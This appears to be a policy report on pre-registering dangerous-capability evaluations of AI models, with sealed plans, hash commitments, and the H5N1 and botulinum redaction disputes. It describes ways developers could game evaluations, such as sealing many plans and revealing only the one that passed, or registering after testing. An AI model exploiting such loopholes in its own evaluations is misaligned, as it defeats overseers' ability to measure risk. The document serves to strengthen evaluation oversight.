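*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a harmless procedure with bacteria. Three of the five people with AI and one of the five without it completed the procedure on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Staff helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

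They concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and samples will always be small. They would rather record in detail where and how AI helps, which is useful for designing safeguards. The Active Site trial gives their view some support, since its 153 participants were too few to measure a modest effect. But to make a release decision, developers need some idea of how much uplift the evidence rules out, and they can't get that from a description. Researchers could also register a descriptive study by fixing in advance which steps they will observe and how they will score them.

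Their best suggestion is to let every participant attempt every stage, even after failing an earlier one. In the Active Site trial, participants could not try virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, so the comparison on the later task partly reflects which participants reached it.

The largest effect comes from a computer-based study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so participants weren't getting the best out of the AI.

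A registered plan could have addressed some minor issues in the study. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. The team reasonably stopped collecting data early on one benchmark after a few people found its questions online, but a plan could have set the rule for stopping. The staff who collected the data did not see the results until they had finished, so the results could not influence how they collected it.

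| Study | Participants | Type of task | Registered plan | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | Written answers | None mentioned | One sample task; the others and the marking guide withheld |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory | None mentioned in the methods | Procedure described openly |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | On screen | None mentioned in the methods | Some benchmarks public, others private |
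| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | Two, both before unblinding | Plans, success criteria and analysis code |

Participants in Zhang's trial and Active Site's used many of the same models, so better AI can't explain why the effect was about fourfold in Zhang's and 1.4-fold in Active Site's. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That seems likely, and it makes the choice of task at least as important as the choice of statistical test. A developer could get a low or high figure just by choosing which kind of trial to register.

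Weak elicitation probably lowered the laboratory result too. All of Active Site's participants had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would not necessarily have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

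### Trials that fall behind the models

These studies tested models that developers have since surpassed. Active Site's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The null result is a useful baseline for novices with those models, but it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the best models of late 2026.

In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmarks. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. Reusing one registered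 plan would also make the results easier to compare and leave less room to adjust the design each time.

Righetti accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release. A developer can't do that once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Small trials before release can't compensate for this on their own, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift trials often had only 8 to 10 participants.

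In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI developer Reflection describes a small trial that gave novices five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using either its own Beam model or Kimi K3, a rival model. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection noted the small sample and a significant outlier, but concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing the two models can't show that, because both might help equally. The conclusion would have to rest on how poor the plans were in absolute terms, and a small sample with an outlier is weak evidence of that. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Those trials would be a good place to register the primary outcome and the largest tolerable uplift before the results come in.

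## Registration templates and reporting standards for AI evaluations

A developer that wants to register a trial like Reflection's can start from one of several templates. None fully covers plans whose most important parts are secret, but a developer could assemble most of a procedure from them. The developer would publish the threshold and the size of the test, lodge the prompts and questions with a trusted third party, and publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed text, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but can later be used to check that it hasn't changed. The cryptography is easier than finding competent people to read the sealed plan and making developers account for every plan they lodge.

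### Four proposals compared

PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues, and Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents help researchers plan an evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* and the STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues mainly cover what to report afterwards.

| Field | PREP-Eval | STREAM | Vaccaro's template | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI evaluation | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Experiments on AI agents | Published benchmark results |
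| Registration | After the third of six phases | Developer states whether it registered | Before data collection | Left to separate registries |
| Decision rule | Success criteria and planned analysis | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Main outcome, statistical test and threshold | Scoring rule for each result |
| Elicitation | Part of the evaluation design | Prompts, tools, budgets and fine-tuning | Exact prompts, settings and budgets | Basic prompt and sampling settings |
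| Pilot work | After registration, with changes documented | No criterion | Before registration, with attempts disclosed | Left to separate registries |
| Sensitive details | Private plan, open to third parties or review boards | Independent party sees them and makes a statement | Intended for public registries | Fields may stay blank |

PREP-Eval's six phases are goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. Evaluators register after the third phase and complete the registration at the end of the sixth, when they explain any departures from the plan. Pilot tests are part of the fourth phase, so they come after registration. Vaccaro has researchers do their pilot work before registering and disclose it. Piloting first suits dangerous-capability evaluations better, because testers do much of their elicitation during the pilot, and a plan registered before the pilot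 has to leave the prompts and settings unspecified.

An evaluator could also register twice. Vaccaro allows staged plans, in which researchers fix in advance how pilot results will change the design, for example by giving the model a longer context if it gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right. The UK AI Security Institute's plans leave out the final prompts. A second, much shorter registration would record them after tuning and before the scored run. It would cause little delay, because a checker could compare the prompts with the approved guidelines later.

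McCaslin and colleagues give the most thought to what result would change a developer's mind. They recommend that developers state the rule for this and say whether they registered it publicly or with a credible third party. In their hypothetical example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Outsiders could check a rule like this, but three out of five is too lenient for dangerous capabilities, because a model that raised novices' success rate by 60 points would keep its lower risk level if it met only one other condition.

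The criterion is also easy to satisfy, because STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of testing. Read literally, the criterion gives full credit to a developer that describes which results would have changed its conclusion and admits that it registered nothing.

Secrecy causes the most trouble for Vaccaro's template, because it requires the exact wording of every prompt, which a hazardous evaluation has to keep secret. In place of such details, McCaslin and colleagues accept an attestation "relevant to this information", which could mean anything from confirming that someone has received the details to judging their quality. Reed and colleagues want the third party to verify that the elicitation followed best practice and to say so publicly. That seems the right reading of the attestation, since confirming receipt would show readers only that someone has the details.

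PREP-Eval has had little testing on studies that are still being planned. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, but five apply it after the fact to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. They say it is less suitable for uplift studies because it treats the AI system, rather than the person using it, as the thing under test. They also leave running a registry to others.

Vaccaro cites Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a set-up that gives the wanted result. Other researchers would rather share code than register experiments, but shared code shows only the final set-up, not the ones the researcher abandoned, and developers could not safely publish the code for a hazardous evaluation.

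### What developers and evaluators do now

Individual model reports met fewer of STREAM's criteria than the combined total from Reed and colleagues suggests. OpenAI's o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19. The Claude report gives no example from one private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether it tests recall of facts or the ability to plan.

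Anthropic publishes a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers go further and publicly register an indicative set of results. Developers could still override it, because some prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole. This is a reasonable first step, since a developer that overrides its own registered rule has to explain why.

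*Evaluation Cards* audits a much larger set of results, about 100,000 from 5,816 models, though it isn't limited to dangerous capabilities. It found that 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. This is a reason for some caution about a single score on a secret test, since scores diverge this often even on benchmarks that several organisations can run.

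The AI Security Institute comes closest to registering its evaluations. It prepares a plan before testing, which leaves less to do once testing starts and gives research directors and outside advisers time to comment. The plan includes the headline claims that staff expect to make. Drafting these early could tempt staff to fit the results to them, but it also produces a prediction that someone could later compare with the results. The Institute does not mention publishing the plan or giving a copy to an outside body, so the plan works more as quality control than as a commitment to readers.

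### A registered report with confidential parts

A sealed registration could combine these pieces. The evaluator would divide the plan into open fields, which anyone can read from the start, and sealed fields, which only the third party and its reviewers see:

| Part of the plan | Open | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Type of attacker, resources, general kind of harm | Specific route to the harm |
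| Model | Version, and which safeguards are off | Methods for bypassing safeguards |
| Test items | Number, format and authors' qualifications | Questions, tasks and answers |
| Elicitation | Staff hours, computing budget, general kinds of technique | Prompts, tools and fine-tuning data |
| Scoring | Number of runs, how to combine them, treatment of refusals | Grading guide |
| Decision | Rule-out threshold and what happens above it | Nothing |
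| Pilot work | Number of set-ups tried | Logs and scores |

Many of the open fields are numbers, such as the pass mark or the number of runs, which don't help an attacker. The threat model can also be fairly specific. An invented example in STREAM describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and about $15,000. If the AI model is still a commercial secret, the entry could use a code name until release, as the AI Security Institute already does in its pre-release tests.

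A third party, such as a government institute, would appoint the reviewers. They would need to include a specialist in the field, someone experienced in elicitation and a statistician, none of them paid by the developer. The statistician could work mostly from the open fields, while the others would have to read the sealed ones under security rules. The reviewers would assess the plan before anyone runs the test, as at Stage 1 of an ordinary registered report. Once they approve it, the third party would publish the open fields, a hash of the sealed ones and the date the result is due.

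A journal can promise to publish a study because it controls what it prints, but AI research has few similar arrangements. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI venues do not require pre-registration, and mention only small initiatives such as workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Developers also publish their own model reports. To replace the journal's promise, the developer would have to sign a contract before testing that lets the third party publish the main result, whatever it is, on the due date, with hazardous details removed. The due date shouldn't depend on the model's release, or a developer could withhold a result by delaying the model or using it only in-house.

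Carro and colleagues have evaluators explain departures from the plan in the final report, but logging them as they happen is safer. Each entry would give the date, the field that changed, the reason in general terms, and whether anyone had seen results from the scored tasks. An entry might read "day 3: doubled the computing budget because runs were stopping early; no scores seen", with the details kept under seal. If the evaluator changes the threshold or the grading after seeing scores, the third party should report the result under both the original and revised versions. The third party would publish the departures with its attestation.

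### Fixing a sealed plan with a hash

Under this arrangement, readers have to trust the third party not to swap the plan later. A cryptographic commitment removes the need for that trust. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. SHA-3-512, a widely used standard, always produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts that give the same string.

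A commitment works as follows:

1. The evaluator finishes the sealed plan, *m*, and generates a long random number, *r*.
2. The evaluator joins the two and computes their hash, *c* = H(*r*, *m*).
3. The registry publishes *c* with the date. The evaluator keeps *r* and *m* secret, apart from a copy for the third party.
4. Later, anyone entitled to check the plan receives *r* and *m*, computes the hash and compares it with *c*. If they match, this is the plan the evaluator committed to.

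The random number stops outsiders from guessing the plan. If they know the template and are missing only which of 40 topics the test covers and which of 25 standard prompts it uses, there are 1,000 possible plans. Without the random number, an outsider could hash all 1,000 in well under a second and see which one matches. A 256-bit random number adds about 10^77 possibilities for each plan, far too many to try. The evaluator can also hash each part of the plan separately, with its own random number, and later show a checker the grading guide without revealing the prompts.

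A match proves that the text existed when the registry published the hash and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the plan was good, that it was the only one, that the testers followed it, or that it came before the results. A developer could run the tests first and then commit to a plan that suits the results. Vaccaro's template makes researchers declare that they have not begun collecting data, which discourages lying but can't prevent it. Carro and colleagues point out that reviewers can prevent this by requiring even minor changes to the plan, presumably because the existing results would then no longer fit it. An outside body could also hold the scored questions and release them only after registration, so that no scores could exist before the plan.

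An evaluator with an awkward result might also claim to have lost *r*, and then nobody could check the plan, so the third party needs its own copy. Zero-knowledge proofs, a more elaborate technique, can establish some facts about a sealed text without opening it.

### Anthropic's ledger of undisclosed software flaws

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so disclosing their details would be irresponsible. The blog post *Phase Shift* says that Anthropic's report used SHA-3 commitments, and counts them among the reasons to take the findings seriously. The commitments are a reason to think that Anthropic won't change its claims later, but they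 aren't evidence that the flaws are real.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of software flaws, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. Each entry starts as a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, the entry also shows its status and severity. When the disclosure period ends, the entry shows the project and the type of flaw, and readers can check the published details against the hash. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays on the ledger, marked as withdrawn.

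This is a working precedent for committing to thousands of secrets and revealing them in stages, but only a partial one for registering plans. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and acknowledges that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. This uncertainty hardly matters for a software flaw, which is real regardless of when it was found. But a registered plan is of little use without a reliable date, so an independent registry would have to supply one.

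Software flaws are also easier to check than elicitation, because someone else can reproduce them. Outside firms reviewed 6,376 of the candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2%. No comparable test exists for whether testers tried hard enough to elicit an ability, so checking a sealed plan would depend more on reviewers' judgement. A flaw also becomes much less dangerous once people install the fix, whereas a good elicitation method may stay hazardous for years. The method behind the hash might therefore be disclosed only to vetted checkers and never to the public.

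### Many sealed plans with one revealed

Hashes take almost no effort to produce, so a developer could seal many plans and reveal only the one that worked. If the threshold were also secret, the developer could seal a plan for each of the 21 possible pass marks on a 20-task test and later reveal the one whose pass mark equalled its model's score. Publishing the threshold prevents this, but the developer could still seal ten plans with different prompts. The model in the earlier example, which passes a single 20-task test 25% of the time, would pass at least one of ten independent tests about 95% of the time.

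The remedy is to count the plans registered for each model. A registry could list every plan under the model's name and accept a result only if its plan was listed before testing began. The developer would have to either publish a result for each plan or withdraw the plan and state why. Everyone could then see that a developer had registered ten plans for one model, even if their contents were sealed. The count wouldn't reveal private tests that the developer never registered, so the third party also needs the pilot logs.

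A developer may have good reasons to try several set-ups. Vaccaro suggests registering all of them, along with a rule for combining the results, such as reporting the worst case, which for a dangerous capability is the highest score.

### Gaps that point to dangerous topics

A registry might also reveal what it is supposed to protect. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, warns that if a registry leaves out hazardous research, a novice could find the dangerous topics by looking for gaps. Researchers who register a study and then publish nothing may also reveal something. The post concedes that the worry about gaps may be too broad, since it would count against any clear map of a field.

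Sealed entries mostly solve the problem of gaps in the registry, because hazardous work is listed like everything else, under a broad label such as "biology". Developers already say publicly that they test for biological and chemical misuse, so a label that broad gives attackers no new information. A narrower label might, so reviewers should be able to broaden it.

Missing results are harder to deal with. If developers usually publish within a month of registering a test and one entry stays empty, people will guess that the result was alarming. Publishing the main result of every registered test on its due date would prevent this guessing, but it would also make alarming results public. An attacker would learn that the model can help, though not how. That risk seems acceptable, because developers already made similar announcements in 2025. If developers need time to add safeguards, the registry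 could set the same delay for every test, so that people can't infer the result from a delay.

### Short schedules and outdated models

Carro and colleagues concede that PREP-Eval is poorly suited to very short timelines, which are common before a release. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute needs one to two weeks for its quickest tier of tests, including quality checks and reporting, and its deepest tests can take several weeks. These schedules would be too short for a full round of peer review.

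But reviewers can assess the plan without the model. A third party could approve a standing plan once or twice a year, and each new model would need only a short entry with its version, the date and any changes. The Institute is also considering doing most of its testing on earlier models that closely resemble the final one, which would leave more time.

Carro and colleagues think their protocol may be counterproductive for routine evaluations whose methods and decision rules are already standard. But a standing plan takes little effort, and it stops a developer from quietly adjusting a routine test when a model comes close to the threshold. The bigger risk is that the plan becomes outdated as people find better elicitation methods, so it should let testers add methods that raise the score, as long as they log them.

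Slow publication can also make a result obsolete. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models in academic papers were behind the best available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The gap was 3.52 points in papers that stated their test dates.

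This gap already exists when researchers run their tests, so slow journals can't be the only cause. Many papers test older or cheaper models, but an evaluator with pre-release access doesn't need to. A registry could then post the result as soon as the third party has checked it, without waiting for a journal.

Even a promptly reported result goes out of date when the model changes, so an attestation should name the exact model version it covers and lapse when the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to predict how much performance will improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for models whose weights anyone can download. These predictions will often be wrong, but registering them would at least let outsiders see which developers tend to guess too low.

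## Two cases of withheld details in biology

A sealed plan is useful only if the right outsiders can get access to it in time, and two public disputes in biology show how access can fail. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two papers on bird flu be published without their methods, which vetted scientists would receive separately. Four months later nobody had set up a way to share the methods, and both papers were published in full. In 2013 researchers in California reported a new botulinum toxin and withheld its gene sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. A federal laboratory had been asking for the bacterium since 2011 to test the toxin. It received the bacterium in January 2014 and had found by the end of that year that an existing antitoxin worked.

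### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By May 2012 the World Health Organization had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. The NIH did not realise that the results could be misused until the teams submitted their manuscripts.

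The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprinted *Nature* feature, describes hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never recommended restricting a paper before, and the journals were free to ignore its advice.

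The board wanted scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the missing details. On 20 December the NIH announced that the government was working on a secure way to share them. The announcement, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), didn't specify who would run the system or who would qualify for access. The editors of both journals said they would consider redacting the papers only if such a system existed.

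### Why nobody built the sharing system

Export control law was one obstacle. US and Dutch law restrict the export of information that could help someone make a weapon, but exempt basic research that scientists share openly. Both teams had reluctantly agreed to limited distribution and, according to NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), lost the exemption as a result. Restricting the papers therefore made it harder to share them even with people everyone trusted. When the board met again in March 2012, the foreign experts who attended could read the revised papers only under special export licences, on paper copies that they had to return.

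Freedom-of-information law was another obstacle. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that these laws in other countries, together with the export rules, made it impossible to set up a system quickly. Presumably, a public laboratory abroad that received the details might have had to release them to anyone who asked.

Officials also had to decide who could see the withheld details. In February 2012 the WHO brought together 22 people, mostly flu researchers, who asked what the criteria for access would be, which organisation would govern it, and whether the details would stay confidential once many laboratories had them. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because the public health need was urgent, though they thought a sharing system might be needed in future. Gottron and Shea also ask what the penalty for a leak would be and what would happen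 when someone published new work based on the restricted details. An agency would have had to run the system, but Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on".

These obstacles look surmountable. Gottron and Shea point out that the US government already vets researchers who handle dangerous pathogens and runs restricted databases, and they think enough federal money might have solved the problem. The difficulty was solving it from scratch in four months. The board had recommended in 2007 that the government develop strategies for communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication, but little came of it because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures.

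### The reversal and the dispute over redaction

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told NPR that officials had said legal and security obstacles ruled out sharing the details with only some people. The board's milder account, in the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), is that officials had not yet found a mechanism but were still looking. In practice, the members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific revisions.

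They also had new evidence. Both teams had revised their papers, and Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help an attacker. They also doubted the benefit, since wild viruses may evolve differently from laboratory ones and existing surveillance was poorly equipped to use the findings.

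Supporters of redaction mostly argued from caution. Arturo Casadevall, a board member, had been uneasy about censoring a paper until the data convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat. Another member, Michael Osterholm, repeatedly pointed out that nobody could take the details back once they were public. Among the opponents, the virologist Peter Palese called control over access unacceptable in *Don't censor life-saving science* (2012), and *Nature*'s editors judged that withholding the papers posed a greater risk to health than publishing them.

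Some participants at the WHO meeting argued that redaction would achieve little, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. That is a fair reason to expect less protection from redaction, but it also weakens the claim that redaction would have crippled surveillance, since surveillance specialists could have filled in the gaps too.

The diplomatic objection was harder to answer. Countries where H5N1 circulates supply the virus samples that researchers need, and in 2011 they had agreed to share samples and receive some of the benefits under a WHO framework. When Americans decided to redact the results, it sounded to officials in a country like Indonesia as if the Americans were keeping the results for themselves.

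After the March meeting, Osterholm complained that the presentations had been one-sided. The NIH denied this. It had funded both studies and it managed the board, and some board members held NIH grants. Imperiale admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending a funder, but he says he voted according to his conscience.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, after a further delay because the Dutch government required an export permit before the team could submit its final manuscript. The board's chair, Paul Keim, and several other members said they would still have preferred controlled access, but that option was no longer available. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the board thought openness was best. In November 2012 the board reported that there was still no option between open publication and classification.

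### The type H toxin

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin in case someone uses it as a weapon. On 7 October 2013, a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new form of the toxin in a sample from a sick baby. The team called it type H, the first new type in more than 40 years. Tests in mice suggested that none of the available antitoxins worked against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to deposit gene sequences in a public database, but it let the team withhold this one. The journal planned to add the sequence once someone had made an antitoxin, according to Scientific American.

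In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) praised the decision. All six had been on the advisory board during the H5N1 dispute, and they saw the toxin papers as a sign that redaction could work after all. But they asked how responsible scientists would get the sequence, who would count as responsible, and when the secrecy would end.

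The journal's editors had expected the team to share its strains and data with reputable scientists, but NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found from internal emails that it did not. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterium in 2011. Officials from several agencies asked again when they met Arnon in May 2012, because they wanted to know whether the stockpiled treatments worked. That September, an NIH official wrote to Arnon that he was ready to "declare defeat". Federal officials had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department had told reporters that they had, but later corrected itself.

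Arnon worried that Iran might use the sequence to make a weapon. He also feared that hackers would steal it, or that someone would request it under California's public records law. Leonard Smith, an army scientist who had wanted the bacterium and calls himself a friend of Arnon, would not say whether the decision was right.

Outside researchers received none of the withheld material. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Germany, said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson, who had studied the bacterium for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, was also refused. In a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014), Johnson argued that the published experiments did not establish a new type. The strain made two toxins at once, which made the mouse tests hard to interpret, and he thought the results pointed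 to a hybrid of two known types. An expert could therefore see from the published parts of the papers that the claim of a new type might be wrong, but couldn't settle the question without the material.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC first asks for the bacterium |
| May 2012 | Federal officials ask Arnon for it at a meeting |
| October 2013 | The type H papers appear without the sequence |
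| January 2014 | The CDC receives the bacterium |
| December 2014 | Scientists at the FDA publish the sequence, and the CDC says the stockpiled antitoxin works |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their tests |

Johnson was right about the hybrid. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that the toxin combines parts of types A and F, and that the part the immune system recognises closely resembles type A. The stockpiled antitoxin protected mice and also worked in tests on nerve cells.

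Nobody is sure why the California team got a different answer. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's study, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that the California team had used an older military antitoxin that may have lost potency, but she called this a guess. The original alarm had some basis. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, notes that existing antitoxins work less efficiently against the hybrid than against the standard toxins.

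### How long the false alarm lasted

The claim that no antitoxin worked stood publicly for about 14 months, from October 2013 to December 2014. The journal's readers waited 20 months for the published tests. The officials responsible for the stockpile, who knew about the toxin well before the public did, faced about three years of uncertainty.

Earlier access would probably have prevented the public alarm. The CDC showed that the antitoxin worked within 11 months of receiving the bacterium. If Arnon had handed over the bacterium at the meeting in May 2012 and the CDC had worked at the same speed, it would have had this result by about April 2013, roughly six months before the papers appeared.

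That estimate could be too optimistic. The CDC might have worked more slowly before the papers made the toxin famous. It also used a recently licensed antitoxin, and if Maslanka's guess is right, a test with the older one could have repeated California's mistake. But several laboratories wanted to study the toxin, and it seems unlikely that all of them would have made the same error.

The sequence alone might not have been enough. Arnon's team had it all along and still concluded that the toxin was a new type, so letting people outside the team look at the evidence mattered at least as much. According to CIDRAP, Keim approved of the redaction in a commentary but thought the bacterium could have gone to other laboratories sooner, perhaps before publication. He also argued that the team could have shared the sequence confidentially under the agreements that laboratories already sign when they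 exchange materials. Instead, other scientists had to determine the sequence again.

### Why one kind of access was harder than the other

In the H5N1 case, hardly anyone doubted the results. Surveillance laboratories in many countries wanted to use the details, so any system for sharing them had to reach a large and changing group of people across borders. In the toxin case, a few specialists wanted to check whether the claim was true. US rules on dangerous pathogens already provided a channel for that by letting approved laboratories send strains to each other, and California eventually used it.

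Controlled-access replication of an AI evaluation is closer to the toxin case, since a handful of vetted teams could do the checking. Access on that scale worked even in the H5N1 dispute. The board's members received the full manuscripts by courier with instructions to destroy them afterwards, and the people at the WHO meeting read them under tight security. The failure to build a worldwide system is weak evidence against letting three or four teams see a developer's elicitation methods. It is better evidence that the arrangements have to exist before anyone needs them, which is also why some fields keep standing networks of vetted laboratories.

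Arnon made the claim about the toxin and also decided who could check it. He may have acted entirely out of concern for security, but an outsider had no way to tell that from a wish to keep rivals away. Keim suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date when the secrecy ends. One of the journal's peer reviewers had proposed something similar. The reviewer agreed that immediate release was too risky but wanted the team to publish everything after a year or two, once there were countermeasures.

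A government institute that holds sealed plans for AI evaluations could face the same legal problems. It would need to know in advance whether a records request could force it to open a plan, and whether sending the plan to a foreign partner counts as an export.

Two cases can't show how often withholding details does harm. Both are well known because they turned into public fights, and quieter cases leave little trace. *Hey, You've Got to Hide Your Work Away* (Malakoff, 2013) describes how US Army scientists in the 1990s accidentally made a virus that resisted a potential treatment, then destroyed the experiment without publishing it. It also cites a count of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to 11 microbiology journals over five years, of which six raised concerns about misuse. The journals published four of the six but not the other two, whose authors had wanted to withhold their methods. Nor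 can anyone say whether publishing the H5N1 papers in full did more good than harm, because no one can observe what would have happened if the journals had redacted them.

The toxin case also differs from most AI evaluations in that the mistake overstated the danger. Arnon's team reported a toxin with no antitoxin, which frightened federal officials into repeatedly asking for the bacterium. If a developer wrongly reports that its model is harmless, few people will spend two years demanding the evidence. Checkers should therefore get access automatically, even when the result alarms no one.

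### Later rules and proposals for tiered access

The US government responded to the H5N1 dispute mainly by trying to identify such research earlier. A policy released in March 2012, while the board was meeting, requires federal agencies to review the work they fund on certain pathogens and toxins. Gottron and Shea report that the NIH reviewed 785 projects and found ten that raised serious concerns about misuse. If other precautions fall short, an agency can ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it. From August 2013, the NIH also required researchers on such projects to plan how they would control the sharing of sensitive results and to show the agency manuscripts at least ten days before submission. Early review gives people more time to arrange access, but it doesn't provide a place to keep the data or people to vet the users.

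*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, describes proposals from early 2026 that go further. In *Science*, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues suggest five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use. Most biological data would stay open. The stricter levels would cover a narrow set of new data on viruses, chosen for how much it could add to the dangerous abilities of AI models trained on it. Medical researchers already use private health records under controlled access, for example through OpenSAFELY in the UK. A separate proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme would apply similar tiers to biological AI tools.

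Agreeing on tiers in advance would remove some of the improvisation that made the H5N1 plan fail, but it would not by itself change export law or secure an agency to run the system. The blog post adds that university promotion committees reward researchers for releasing data and software openly, so academics may see little reason to do the extra work of restricting them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that tiers could delay laboratories that need data fast during an outbreak. The flu researchers at the WHO meeting had objected to redaction for much the same reason.

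Both proposals call for regular reassessment, and the toxin case shows why. In 2013 a reviewer would reasonably have put the toxin's sequence in the strictest tier because of a claim that turned out to be wrong. If that tier had also excluded the laboratories that could test the claim, the sequence might have stayed there.

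## Checking by vetted outsiders in chemistry, nuclear weapons and economics

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning them, keeps a standing network of vetted laboratories, so it doesn't have to improvise one in a crisis, as US officials tried to do over H5N1. American nuclear weapons laboratories review each other's secret designs, and a French agency re-runs researchers' calculations on confidential data. The OPCW's laboratories have the best proof of competence, because they regularly take tests with known answers and the OPCW publishes their grades. The weapons laboratories have had no comparable test of a complete design since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. The French agency's check is the narrowest, because it covers only the calculations.

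### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

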